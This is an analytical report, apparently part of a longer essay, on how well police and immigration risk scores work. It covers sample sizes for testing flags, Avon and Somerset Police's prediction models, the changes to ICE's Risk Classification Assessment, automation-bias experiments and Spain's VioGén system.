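The number of flags a force must follow up depends on how precise an answer it wants. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where n is the number of flags, p is the expected PPV and m is the margin of error. For a PPV near 10%, measured to within 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03², or about 384.

| Margin of error | Flags to follow up, for a PPV near 10% |
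|---|---|
| 5 points | 138 |
| 3 points | 384 |
| 1 point | 3,457 |

A tool that raises ten flags a week would produce 384 in about nine months. If the outcome is violence within a year, the force must wait another year for the last results, which is manageable for most police forces. But the flags must be a random sample, and the force must find out what happened in nearly every case. If it follows up 284 people, finds that 28 were violent and loses track of the other 100, the PPV among all 384 could be anything from 7% to 33%.

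Measuring the effect of a response takes more cases. A lottery would need about 430 flags in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that a visit cuts violence from 10% to 5%, and more if it randomised whole districts.

Sensitivity is far harder to measure when threats are rare. Suppose an agency screens a million people, flags 10,000 of them and finds that 1,000 of the flags are correct. It then audits 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged people. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged people is a real threat, the audit should find about three.

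Three missed threats in a sample of 3,000 unflagged people suggest about 990 among all unflagged people, which would mean that the tool catches about half of all threats. But a count of three could easily arise by chance from a much lower or higher rate. The 95% interval runs from about 200 to about 2,900 missed threats, so the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 26% to 83%. Even if the true number were 990, about one audit in twenty would find no missed threats, and an agency might then wrongly conclude that its tool misses nobody.

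To narrow the range to about 45% to 56%, the agency would have to audit nearly 100,000 people. It could audit fewer by drawing more names from just below the threshold, where missed threats are probably more common, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the calculation. It would still need some names from the bottom of the scale, because threats the designers never thought of may have very low scores.

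### Avon and Somerset

Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol and the surrounding area, had years of data and its own data scientists but could not show that most of its models worked. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess, June 2026) reports on hundreds of pages that WIRED, the non-profit newsroom Liberty Investigates and their partners obtained through records requests. Liberty Investigates' parent organisation, Liberty, is not neutral because it supports a Bristol man's legal case over the force's software, but the most damaging evidence comes from the force's and the council's own documents.

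The force built at least 23 models, including some that predict who will commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. It also worked with Bristol City Council on the Think Family Database, which holds records on nearly half a million people. The records range from police intelligence to mental health and free school meals.

A police data scientist used the database to build a model to predict which children were at risk of sexual exploitation. Barnardo's, a children's charity, supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have been victims, and the model looked for other children like them. Persistent absence from school or a concern about mental health raised a child's score, and the software checked whether the child knew any likely victims or perpetrators. According to IICSA, the national inquiry into child sexual abuse, the police received an automated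 weekly list of children at heightened risk.

Developers could at least have tested this model on known victims. Bristol City Council said that the companion score, which covered criminal exploitation, simply added up risk factors because there was not yet a clearly defined group of exploited children on whom to base a prediction. Without such a group, developers would have had no outcomes to use in a held-out test of that score.

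The models then lost much of their information. Police wanted to score children across all five council areas in the region, but data-sharing agreements with the councils other than Bristol stalled. The force stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on its own records of victims and offenders. The sexual exploitation model therefore lost many of the social facts it had depended on, such as a child's problems at school.

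Council staff noticed the change. Children they thought belonged on the lists were missing, and one employee wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Another told reviewers that they used to check all 30 names on a list but had mostly stopped because it took so long. These complaints show that people with local knowledge could see something was wrong, but they don't measure sensitivity. A random audit might have shown how much was wrong.

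In 2023, the non-profit Social Finance reviewed the project for Bristol and the neighbouring Somerset council. Its reviewers found that the database helped child protection staff respond sooner, but they called the risk scores its "weakest element". They wanted to test the models but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Bristol City Council's public account, *Insight Bristol*, lists the benefits the reviewers found but does not mention their criticism of the scores.

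The council shut down both exploitation models in May 2023 as "not fit for operational use", according to The Bristol Cable (2026), a local newspaper that took part in the investigation. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of the reasons. Gary Davies, who led the project, said that social workers never relied on the scores and already knew most of the children at the top of the list. *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) notes that his account is hard to verify without those records. If he is right about the children, even a high PPV would not have shown that the model was useful, because correct flags add little when staff already know the names.

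The police force released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. WIRED gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision (another name for PPV) and that some of their results shifted sharply over time, which is unusual for well-run models. One burglary model had a precision below 10% for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged as likely burglars were wrongly flagged.

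The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model. A spokesperson said the scores continued because an automated audit kept using a static file that nobody had deleted. If so, the model's errors harmed nobody, and the force may deserve some credit for rejecting it. Police also would never have seen the model's flags, so they could not have made its predictions look wrong by acting on them to prevent burglaries. But three years of scores from a static file may provide no more evidence than a single test.

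A model with a precision below 10% can still be good. If one person in 1,000 in the database commits a burglary, a model with a precision of 9% has a likelihood ratio of about 100, far better than any pretrial tool that Pollanen examined. Without the base rate, a reader can tell that most flags were wrong but not how informative the flags were.

The force's Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, has a better record. The table shows some results from Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), a reply to a records request. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

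| What the model predicts | Accuracy | Precision (PPV) | Recall (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (the app's model) | 99.2% | 75.5% | 33.9% |
| Violent reoffending by children | 97.1% | 72.5% | 37.6% |
| Violent reoffending by adults | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Adults who are repeat victims of violence | 99.95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

According to these figures, three in four of the people the app's model flagged reoffended, but the model missed two in three of those who reoffended. The accuracy of 99.2% means little because the other two figures imply a base rate of about 1%, so software that flagged nobody would have been 99.0% accurate. The implied likelihood ratio is about 310, roughly fifty times the top of Pollanen's range for pretrial tools. This may be because a small group of prolific offenders is easy to pick out of a large database, but an independent tester should confirm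 such a strong result before anyone relies on it.

The results for the two adult models look implausibly good. Violence by adults should not be so much easier to predict than reoffending in general, and I know of no sound test in which software predicted 99.6% of it. A common cause of such results is leakage, in which the data used for prediction already contain traces of the outcome, such as an entry an officer made after the new offence. The force has not published enough detail to tell whether this happened.

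The same reply contains a simpler sign of trouble. The force also gave each model's Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary measure that runs from −1 to 1 and can be calculated from the other results. For the app's model it should be about 0.50, but the force reported 0.71. The requester also asked for the numbers of true and false positives, which would have helped to resolve the discrepancy, but Avon and Somerset Police answered that this was "not recorded information".

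The force had safeguards that should have caught such problems. Avon and Somerset Police's web page *Data science* says that the force monitors its models regularly and that an ethics group reviews each product. But a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had not met because no model had raised potential ethical issues. This reasoning is circular, since the group's job was to look for such issues. Cardoso's article for Liberty, *Police use of AI* (2026), traces the same reply to a 2023 records request, so the group may have met since.

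The force checked for bias, and a screenshot shows software comparing the average scores of white people and people of colour and finding no significant difference. This was the wrong test, because two groups can have the same average score while harmless people in one of them are flagged far more often. Eticas noted the lack of more detailed tests by ethnicity, sex and social class.

The force also says on its website that none of its models assesses how likely a person is to commit a crime, or calculates the probability of any event. Yet it describes one of them as giving the "risk of reoffending". If the scores predicted nothing, there would be no outcome to test them against. The force now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

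### Which figures developers report

Avon and Somerset at least released several measures for each model. Kent and colleagues call the reporting of accuracy for risk assessment tools "generally poor". Different studies report different statistics, so a police chief choosing between two tools may have no figure that covers both. Kent and colleagues ask developers to report both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a tool separates people who go on to offend from people who don't, measured by statistics such as AUC and sensitivity. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. Studies largely overlook calibration, although an officer who reads a percentage on a screen will assume it is right.

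The group also wants accuracy figures for every possible threshold. A developer who reports figures for only one threshold can choose the one that makes the score look best, and a police force may need a different threshold, depending on what its officers do with a flag.

The result can also depend on who runs the test. Kent and colleagues cite research showing that studies often report inflated performance when one of their authors has a financial interest in the tool. They found no evidence of an independent evaluation of OASys, which the probation service in England and Wales uses widely to assess offenders. Outside researchers did evaluate ARMS, the national system for managing registered sex offenders, and found inconsistent assessments and other failures that internal monitoring had missed.

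Even so, the group argues that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because the alternative is unaided human judgement, which is also biased and harder to inspect. It cites a review of 31 studies that directly compared the two and generally favoured the tools. The Manchester research also supports this argument. Grogger found that statistical models using police records raised the AUC from 0.515 to as much as 0.64 and cut the share of dangerous cases missed from 89% to as little as 24%. Part of that improvement came from weighting a missed case as five to fifteen times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the models flag more people.

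This is a good argument for building tools and testing them against the officers they would assist. It isn't evidence that a particular untested tool works, so it doesn't support the Bristol exploitation models, whose code was gone by the time reviewers came to test them.

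## How can a score support a decision whatever its accuracy?

A threat score needs to be accurate if an official wants to know how dangerous somebody is. But the score may also determine who has to write an explanation, or who takes the blame if something goes wrong, and it can do that without predicting anything. Similarly, a polygraph can lead people to confess even if it doesn't reliably detect lies.

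The best-documented case is ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), software that recommends whether ICE should hold or release the people it arrests. Evans and Koulish published its scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after a freedom of information fight with DHS that took more than six years. ICE tested the tool in Baltimore and Washington in 2012, extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013, and then used it on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

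### How the tool reaches a recommendation

Congress requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE can choose whether to detain most of the others while their deportation cases continue. It can also set a bond, which a person pays to be released and loses if they don't turn up. Regulations require officers to decide each of these cases individually, based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee.

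The RCA is a points list that produces two scores. The public safety score, which is a threat score, adds points for criminal charges, convictions, warrants and gang links. The flight-risk score originally added points for facts such as having fled before and subtracted points for ties such as a family or a steady address. The software rates each score low, medium or high and looks up the pair of ratings in a table, which gives one of four outputs: release, detain with the chance of bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which makes no recommendation.

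An officer notes whether they agree with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who departs from the recommendation, called an override, must write down why. The detained person can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but for many people ICE's first decision stands, because the hearing is not automatic, many detainees have no lawyer to arrange one, and judges have refused bond in about 54% of hearings since 2001.

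### How ICE changed the scores

A hypothetical man has lived in the United States since 2005. He has two traffic offences from the past five years, a valid identity document, and a home he has shared for years with his wife, a US citizen. His flight risk is low under every version of the rules Evans and Koulish obtained. The table shows how the rest of his assessment changed.

| Rules in force | Points for the two offences | Public safety level | Output |
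|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to January 2014 | 4 | Low (0–4) | Release |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 4 | Medium (4–8) | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 to June 2017 | 0 | Low (0–3) | Release |
| From June 2017 | Any | Any | Never release |

The man's record is the same in every row. In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the "low" band from 4 points to 3, and in February 2015 it stopped counting ordinary traffic offences. The second change was a sensible correction that made the rules more lenient. ICE also reduced the points for petty theft in 2014, and for a year the tool recommended release for people with a low public safety score and a medium flight risk.

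Many of the 2014 changes came from the officials who used the tool. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of its recommendations. Drink-driving was one of the main reasons. In about 30% of cases with a drink-driving charge or conviction, supervisors refused a bond that the tool had recommended. Some field offices detained all drink-drivers automatically, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In January 2014, ICE headquarters told the offices that it was changing the scores to match supervisors' existing decisions more closely, rather than asking the offices to justify these practices. It said it expected fewer overrides as a result.

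One of those changes raised the points for most recent convictions for drug possession from 2 to 4. Together with the lower cutoff, this moved a person with one such conviction from low to medium risk. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the change on whom supervisors had detained. ICE had no evidence that people with these records had committed crimes after release.

The 2015 changes, by contrast, followed President Obama's new priorities for deportation, which included people who had entered the country since January 1, 2014. ICE rewrote the flight-risk score to match. Entering without permission after that date now added 14 points, and 9 were enough for a "high" rating. Family and a settled home could subtract at most 6, so none of these recent arrivals could be rated low. The new score also no longer counted whether a person had previously fled from immigration authorities, one of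 the most direct signs of flight risk.

Deporting recent arrivals first is a policy that a government may choose, but the software presented it to supervisors as a finding about the person. The designers seem to have known the difference between a policy and a finding. For decisions about whether to detain someone, the first version of the tool gave a drink-driving charge 7 points, as many as an intentional killing, but it gave the same charge only 2 points, the score for a low-severity offence, for decisions about how secure a facility that person needed.

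ICE also rewrote the table that turned the two levels into a recommendation. With three levels for each score, there are nine possible pairs. Counting from the rules that Evans and Koulish published, for people whom ICE was free to release:

| Output | Pairs, 2012–14 | Pairs, 2014–15 | Pairs, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Supervisor to determine | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 5 | 2 | 0 |
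| Detain without bond | 0 | 2 | 5 |

This would matter less if ICE had tested the scores against what people did after release. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of factors and their weights, but received nothing that showed where either came from. ICE may have run a test and failed to produce it, but neither a lawsuit nor a detailed settlement revealed one.

### What happened when the tool stopped recommending release

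On June 5, 2017, ICE removed "release" from the list of possible outputs. The people it was arresting were no more dangerous than before, and officers had the same kinds of information about them, so the change was close to an experiment on the effect of the recommendation itself.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in outcomes when a rule changes. The jump measures the effect of the new rule if arrests and instructions to officers were much the same just before and after the change. Hausman found that releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

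If that effect held for all 350,000 assessments in a year, ICE would have kept about 17,500 more people in detention. This is a rough estimate because the method measures the effect around one date and cannot show how long it lasted.

According to Hausman, ICE did more than remove the release option. It also altered the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so that the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations, so his result reflects the combined changes and can't all be attributed to removing the release option.

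*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office, using the agency's own spreadsheets. Hausman did the analysis for the side suing ICE. Until June 5, 2017, the tool recommended release for 69% of the people it rated low for both danger and flight risk. Afterwards it recommended release for none of them, and the share of this group whom ICE detained without bond rose from 53% to 96%.

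ICE described the change more mildly in public. In a statement quoted in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, it acknowledged that the release option was gone but said the tool could still make recommendations on bond. In New York, at least, the tool had not recommended bond for anyone since February 2015.

### Did officers read the output as an estimate or as an order?

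One explanation for Hausman's result is that officers trusted the software and took "detain" to mean that the person was dangerous. Another is that they took the output as an instruction from their superiors and gave little thought to what it implied about risk. Experiments on how people treat machine advice are relevant to the first explanation, but ICE's records allow a more direct test.

Evans and Koulish describe a supervisor's screen that showed both risk levels alongside the recommendation. After June 2017, the recommendation could contradict the risk levels. If officials had been treating the output as an estimate of risk, they should have kept releasing many of the people rated low on both, but almost no officials in New York did.

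In 2018 the New York office assessed 163 people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. The tool recommended detention for 19 and left the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond. Even if all 19 were among them, supervisors detained at least 139 of the 144 people left to them. Misplaced trust in the tool cannot explain those detentions, because it had rated these people low risk and made no recommendation.

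Hausman reports that before the change, ICE officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. In a study of criminal bail that he cites, judges instead overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to a supervisor.

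It may also be that a new policy alone changed detention decisions, and ICE only later changed the software to match. The Trump administration told officers in February 2017 to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that in New York, supervisors' overrides for people with a low public safety rating rose from about 15% that month to almost 40% in May. They conclude that ICE removed the release option partly because its staff were already ignoring it.

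That probably explains why ICE changed the tool, but not why releases across the country dropped abruptly in June, four months after the new instructions. The software seems to have had an effect beyond that of the policy, perhaps because some officers were still willing to release people as long as the tool supported the decision.

The evidence fits the "order" reading better than the "estimate" reading, although officers followed the order far more readily when it was to detain. On either reading, the accuracy of the scores did not affect the result. Even if the tool's likelihood ratio had been twice as high, or half as high, the recommendation to release would have disappeared on the same day.

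### The tool's status in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear how much ICE still relies on the RCA. The agency has since tried to remove most of the choices the tool was meant to inform. On July 8, 2025, it issued guidance on its authority to detain (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy* (Montoya-Galvez, 2026) describes the policy as mandatory detention for many of the immigrants the government is trying to deport, including some who have lived in the country for years.

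When detention is mandatory, a low score cannot lead to release. Under the 2012 rules, if a person had a mandatory-detention charge, their public safety score affected only how secure their accommodation would be.

The federal appeals court in New York rejected the policy in April 2026. Dinan (2026), in *Appeals court rules against ICE's expansive detention policy*, noted that other appeals courts had ruled differently and that the dispute might go to the Supreme Court. Where courts restore ICE's discretion, officers will need a way to decide whom to release, and the RCA or a successor could matter again.

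### The output sets the default

The history of the RCA suggests four ways in which a score can support a decision regardless of its accuracy. The simplest is that the output becomes the default. A supervisor could approve an RCA recommendation without opening the list of factors behind it, but had to fill in a justification to disagree with it.

The removal of bond from the tool's recommendations in 2015 shows how strongly a default can influence decisions. Until mid-February that year, the tool recommended bond in 21% of New York cases. Afterwards, it recommended bond in none of 11,185 cases. Supervisors were still free to set bond, and according to Hausman's declaration they did so 559 times in 2014, 45 times in 2015 and once in 2016. Over the same two years, the share of people detained without bond rose from 60% to 94%.

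This kind of comparison is weaker than the 2017 study because ICE's enforcement priorities changed at the same time, which may have changed the mix of people it arrested. But a change in the mix is very unlikely to explain a drop in the number of people suitable for bond from hundreds to one.

Defaults can also protect people from detention. Under the 2015 rules, ICE made it harder to detain somebody only for abusing a visa by requiring the supervisor to get approval from the head of the field office.

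### The output supplies a written reason

Regulations require an individual decision, so ICE needs something on file to show that an officer made one. The RCA provides this record. After the supervisor decides, the officer prints a summary of the assessment for the person's immigration file. The summary shows that somebody asked the questions and ran the scores, but not that the answers affected the decision.

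A form can override what an officer knows about a person. Evans and Koulish describe an example from ICE's training manual in which a man with gang tattoos was close to the gang in his teens but has since distanced himself and concentrates on supporting his siblings. The manual instructs officers to record him as affiliated with a gang, for the same points as an active member. From February 2015, gang affiliation was worth 9 points, enough by itself for a "high" public safety level and a recommendation of detention without bond.

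The written reason can even be legally wrong. The software marked some people as subject to mandatory detention because of removal charges linked to domestic violence or protection orders, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law. ICE then told these people in its paperwork that no judge could review their detention, so they had to insist on a hearing despite the form.

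Koulish and Evans argue that the individual decision had become a fiction in New York, since ICE detained nearly everybody whatever their risk level. The 2018 figures support them. The office detained without bond 97% of people rated low on both scores, compared with 99% of everyone it assessed. Each person's file still contains a completed assessment form, even though the assessment did very little to distinguish one person from another.

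### The output shifts blame

An official can expect questions after ignoring a warning that proves right, but can blame the software after following one that proves wrong. If the first mistake is 50 times as bad for the official as the second, it makes sense for them to follow any warning with a PPV above about 2% (1 ÷ 51). This applies the earlier rule for weighing the two errors, but uses the consequences for the official instead of the public, so the harm to a wrongly detained person hardly counts.

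There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the other three. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million RCA assessments from 2012 to 2016 and found that officials objected to low ratings more often than to high ones. They suggest that fear of public outcry over a wrong release may be one cause. In a later subset of 157,732 cases, officers disagreed with low ratings for danger more often than with low ratings for flight. This pattern would fit a fear of blame, because a released person who commits a crime attracts far more attention than one who disappears.

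However, the same pattern would appear if officers simply thought crime was worse than absconding. Politics also had an influence. As the 2016 election approached, officers' rate of objection rose from about 4% to almost 14%, though ICE had not changed the scoring. Koulish and Calvo did not measure whether ICE ever punished anyone for a release, so fear of blame remains a plausible motive, but nobody has isolated it.

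Hausman's finding about supervisors supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. After the June 2017 change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's advice. An officer who favoured release could sometimes cite the software in support before the change, but afterwards had only their own judgement to offer.

### The output cannot be refuted

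Suppose ICE detains 100 people whom the tool rates as likely to flee. None of them flees, because they are locked up. The records would look the same whether 90 of them would have fled if released or only 5. With police flags, researchers can sometimes correct for the effect of the police response by comparing similar cases, but when an agency detains almost everyone, there are too few released people for that comparison.

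When ICE releases someone who then misses a hearing or commits a crime, the mistake is visible. A person it detained needlessly has no chance to show that they would have done neither. An agency that learns only from its visible mistakes will keep finding reasons to detain more people.

The New York office released 9 people rated low on both scores between June 2017 and September 2019. Even if ICE had followed up on all of them, 9 cases would have been too few to show whether a low rating was reliable. The supervisors had also picked those 9 people themselves.

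ICE could not check the tool against outcomes. According to Koulish and Evans, the agency has said it instead judges the tool by how often officers override it. The override rate measures how often the software and the staff agree. A tool that exactly copied supervisors' habits would have no overrides, even if the supervisors were wrong about everyone. The published version of *The Human Factor* found that when officials objected to low ratings much more than to high ones, ICE's later scoring updates were more punitive.

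By ICE's measure, the RCA improved a great deal, with officers objecting to about 30% of its outputs in late 2012 and as few as 4% in 2016. Some of the decline came while the scoring stayed the same, so officers may also have grown used to the tool. But the rest came at least partly because ICE rewrote the scoring to suit the officers who were supposed to follow it. A falling override rate does not show whether the predictions became better or worse.

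### When a common score helps

ICE could answer that officers made detention decisions long before the RCA, without recording any points. A common score gives every office the same starting point and leaves a record that others can check. Chugh (2022) accepts that scholars have roundly criticised ICE's tool but argues that risk assessment can still improve due process for detained immigrants. *Risk Assessment and Immigration Court* (2023) weighs the promise of less human bias and less detention against the danger of a false appearance of scientific accuracy.

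*Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of 259,571 people under federal supervision after a conviction, reports in its subtitle that overrides came "without any improvements in prediction". If supervisors do not improve a tool's predictions by overriding it, an agency has good reason to discourage overrides. But that argument assumes that the tool has some predictive value, so it supports holding officers to a tested score and does not justify ICE changing an untested score to match officers' decisions.

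The RCA did not make decisions more consistent in its early years. Headquarters told field offices that the tool did not replace their local bond policies, and in a fifth of cases it returned "supervisor to determine" instead of a recommendation. Decisions in New York became very consistent after 2017, when the office detained nearly everyone. Consistency is worth having when people who pose the same risk get the same treatment, which requires a score that tracks risk and decisions that follow the score.

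The argument about auditing is stronger, and the RCA is the best evidence for it. Without the ratings recorded by the software, researchers could not have shown that ICE was detaining people it had rated as harmless. If officers had relied on unwritten judgement, ICE could have said that each of those people looked dangerous to an officer at the time, and researchers would have had no records to disprove it.

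That audit was possible because ICE stored the risk levels separately from the recommendations, so the levels still showed how the tool had rated each person after ICE changed the recommendations. It also required outsiders to obtain the rules and the data, which they did only by going to court, years after the decisions. Hausman draws the modest conclusion that an agency should announce a policy change made through software as openly as any other. If ICE had announced in June 2017 that the tool would no longer recommend release, Congress and the courts could have debated the change then.

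An audit years later is of little use to a person in detention. Evans and Koulish report that ICE withholds the RCA's results from detainees, their lawyers, and the immigration judges who review the agency's decisions. A woman whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk could therefore spend weeks waiting to persuade a judge of the same thing, with neither of them knowing about the ratings.

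## Do officers and analysts catch a score's mistakes?

Agencies often defend an inaccurate tool by saying that a person reviews its output. DHS says this about ELITE, and the EU's highest court upheld passenger screening partly because staff must check every match. This defence works only if reviewers reject wrong flags more often than correct ones. Reviewers can do this when they have information the software lacked and the power to act on it. In experiments where people had no extra information and didn't know how reliable the advice was, many followed bad advice.

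### What a review has to achieve

Human review is a second test of the people the software flagged. Its likelihood ratio is the share of correct flags that reviewers keep divided by the share of wrong flags they keep. In the earlier example of a million people, 80 of the 8,079 flags were correct. If an analyst approves 95% of both the correct and the wrong flags, the PPV stays at 1%. For half of the approved flags to be correct, an analyst who kept all 80 real threats would have to clear 99% of the harmless people who were flagged.

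The share of results that reviewers override does not show whether they catch a score's mistakes. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 people into dangerous and harmless and gets 100 of them wrong. If officers then reverse 50 of its results, they could be correcting mistakes, adding new ones, or both.

| Which results officers reverse | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
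| Only wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A random 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 50 | 150 |

The override rate is 5% in every row, but officers who override at random leave more mistakes than the software made. To judge a review, we need to know which of the results officers reversed had been wrong. Police forces seldom know this, but researchers in an experiment do, because they set the right answers.

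### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to a robot whose advice is worthless. Participants sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each destination they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

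The robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs, but not that it would disagree half the time regardless of who was right. Participants got no feedback on how well they were doing. The researchers had shown them pictures of children to make them take the task seriously.

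| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants' final answers were less accurate than chance when the robot contradicted them. The robot's advice was random, but most first answers were correct, so its disagreement usually contradicted a correct answer. Participants hardly ever changed their answers when it agreed, so the harm was limited to the half of trials in which it disagreed. Over all trials, accuracy fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

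The participants had understandable reasons to defer. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and they could not look at the photographs again. Those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a better-informed partner is sensible, but they had no evidence that the robot was better informed. A dispatcher who sees a red rating from a company that publishes no error rates is in a similar position.

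The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 68% of disagreements with the humanoid robot and in 65% of disagreements with a machine that answered in a text box, which looks more like police software.

Participants were less willing to switch from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. This may not be true in agencies with different incentives, such as ICE, where supervisors overruled releases far more readily than detentions.

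The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets. Their results show how readily people defer when unsure, but not how often a trained officer would.

### Does knowing about AI help?

In a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI are harder to mislead. The participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft. In most of these rounds, a human analyst or an AI system offered a suggestion after their first answer, and the researchers decided at random whether it was right.

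Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is far lower than Holbrook's figures, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 23% includes rounds in which the suggestion matched the participant's first answer. If half the suggestions were wrong, about half would have contradicted the first answer, and participants could have switched in as many as 46% of those rounds.

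Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. When the advice came from AI, people at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of switching their answer. The chance peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

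If that is right, a short course on AI could make officers more trusting instead of more careful. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. The public has also gained much more experience with AI since 2023, so the peak may have moved.

Switching could also be a good decision, because half the advice was meant to be right. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence for the value of knowledge than the switching rate is, because it suggests that more knowledgeable participants were better at telling good advice from bad.

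Participants who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers on the AI's advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The skilled group also paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested. They followed a system that had "undergone extensive testing and training" about 20% of the time and one still in testing 16% of the time, while the least skilled followed both about equally. Telling officers a tool's error rates may therefore help little unless they are also good at judging cases without it.

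Neither experiment recruited police officers or intelligence analysts. Akue (2026) says that automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare but that experimental evidence from law enforcement and intelligence "remains scarce". Akue's paper, *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, is a master's project at Brunel University listed by the UK's College of Policing.

Akue's experiment gives people with police or intelligence experience an ambiguous counter-terrorism case. The case contains five suspicious signs, such as a person's travel and online searches, each with a plausible innocent explanation. Four groups also see an AI risk score and a suggested action, and a fifth group sees neither. The plan was to finish in September 2026 with at least 120 participants, or about 24 per group. With groups that small, comparing any two would be likely to detect a difference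 only if it were very large, such as 30% of one group choosing to act compared with 70% of the other.

### Spanish police and VioGén

The most quoted evidence about real officers comes from VioGén, the software that Spanish police use to assess the risk to victims of domestic violence. An officer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software gives a risk level. Women at higher levels get more protection, including regular patrols and access to a shelter. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), which cites a New York Times investigation, officers accepted the risk level about 95% of the time, even though they are trained to overrule it when the evidence warrants.

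Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that an algorithm is in effect deciding who gets protection. However, AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% to a 2014 study, so the later reports may all be repeating one old measurement. Spain's interior ministry also introduced a new protocol in January 2025, with its *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad*, so 95% can't be treated as the current rate.

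Even if the figure is correct for its time, it does not prove that officers trusted the software too much. The officer who reviews the score also supplied the answers behind it, so officer and software will often agree because they rely on the same facts. The rules may also have raised the figure. According to a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, an officer can raise VioGén's risk level but can't lower it. An officer who thinks a level is too high therefore has to accept it, and this will appear in the records as agreement.

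Leaving a risk level too low is the more dangerous mistake. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated "low risk" in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. Preventing the next such killing is very hard for an officer, because by November 2024 VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases and rated about 85% of the women as facing little risk. The article also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

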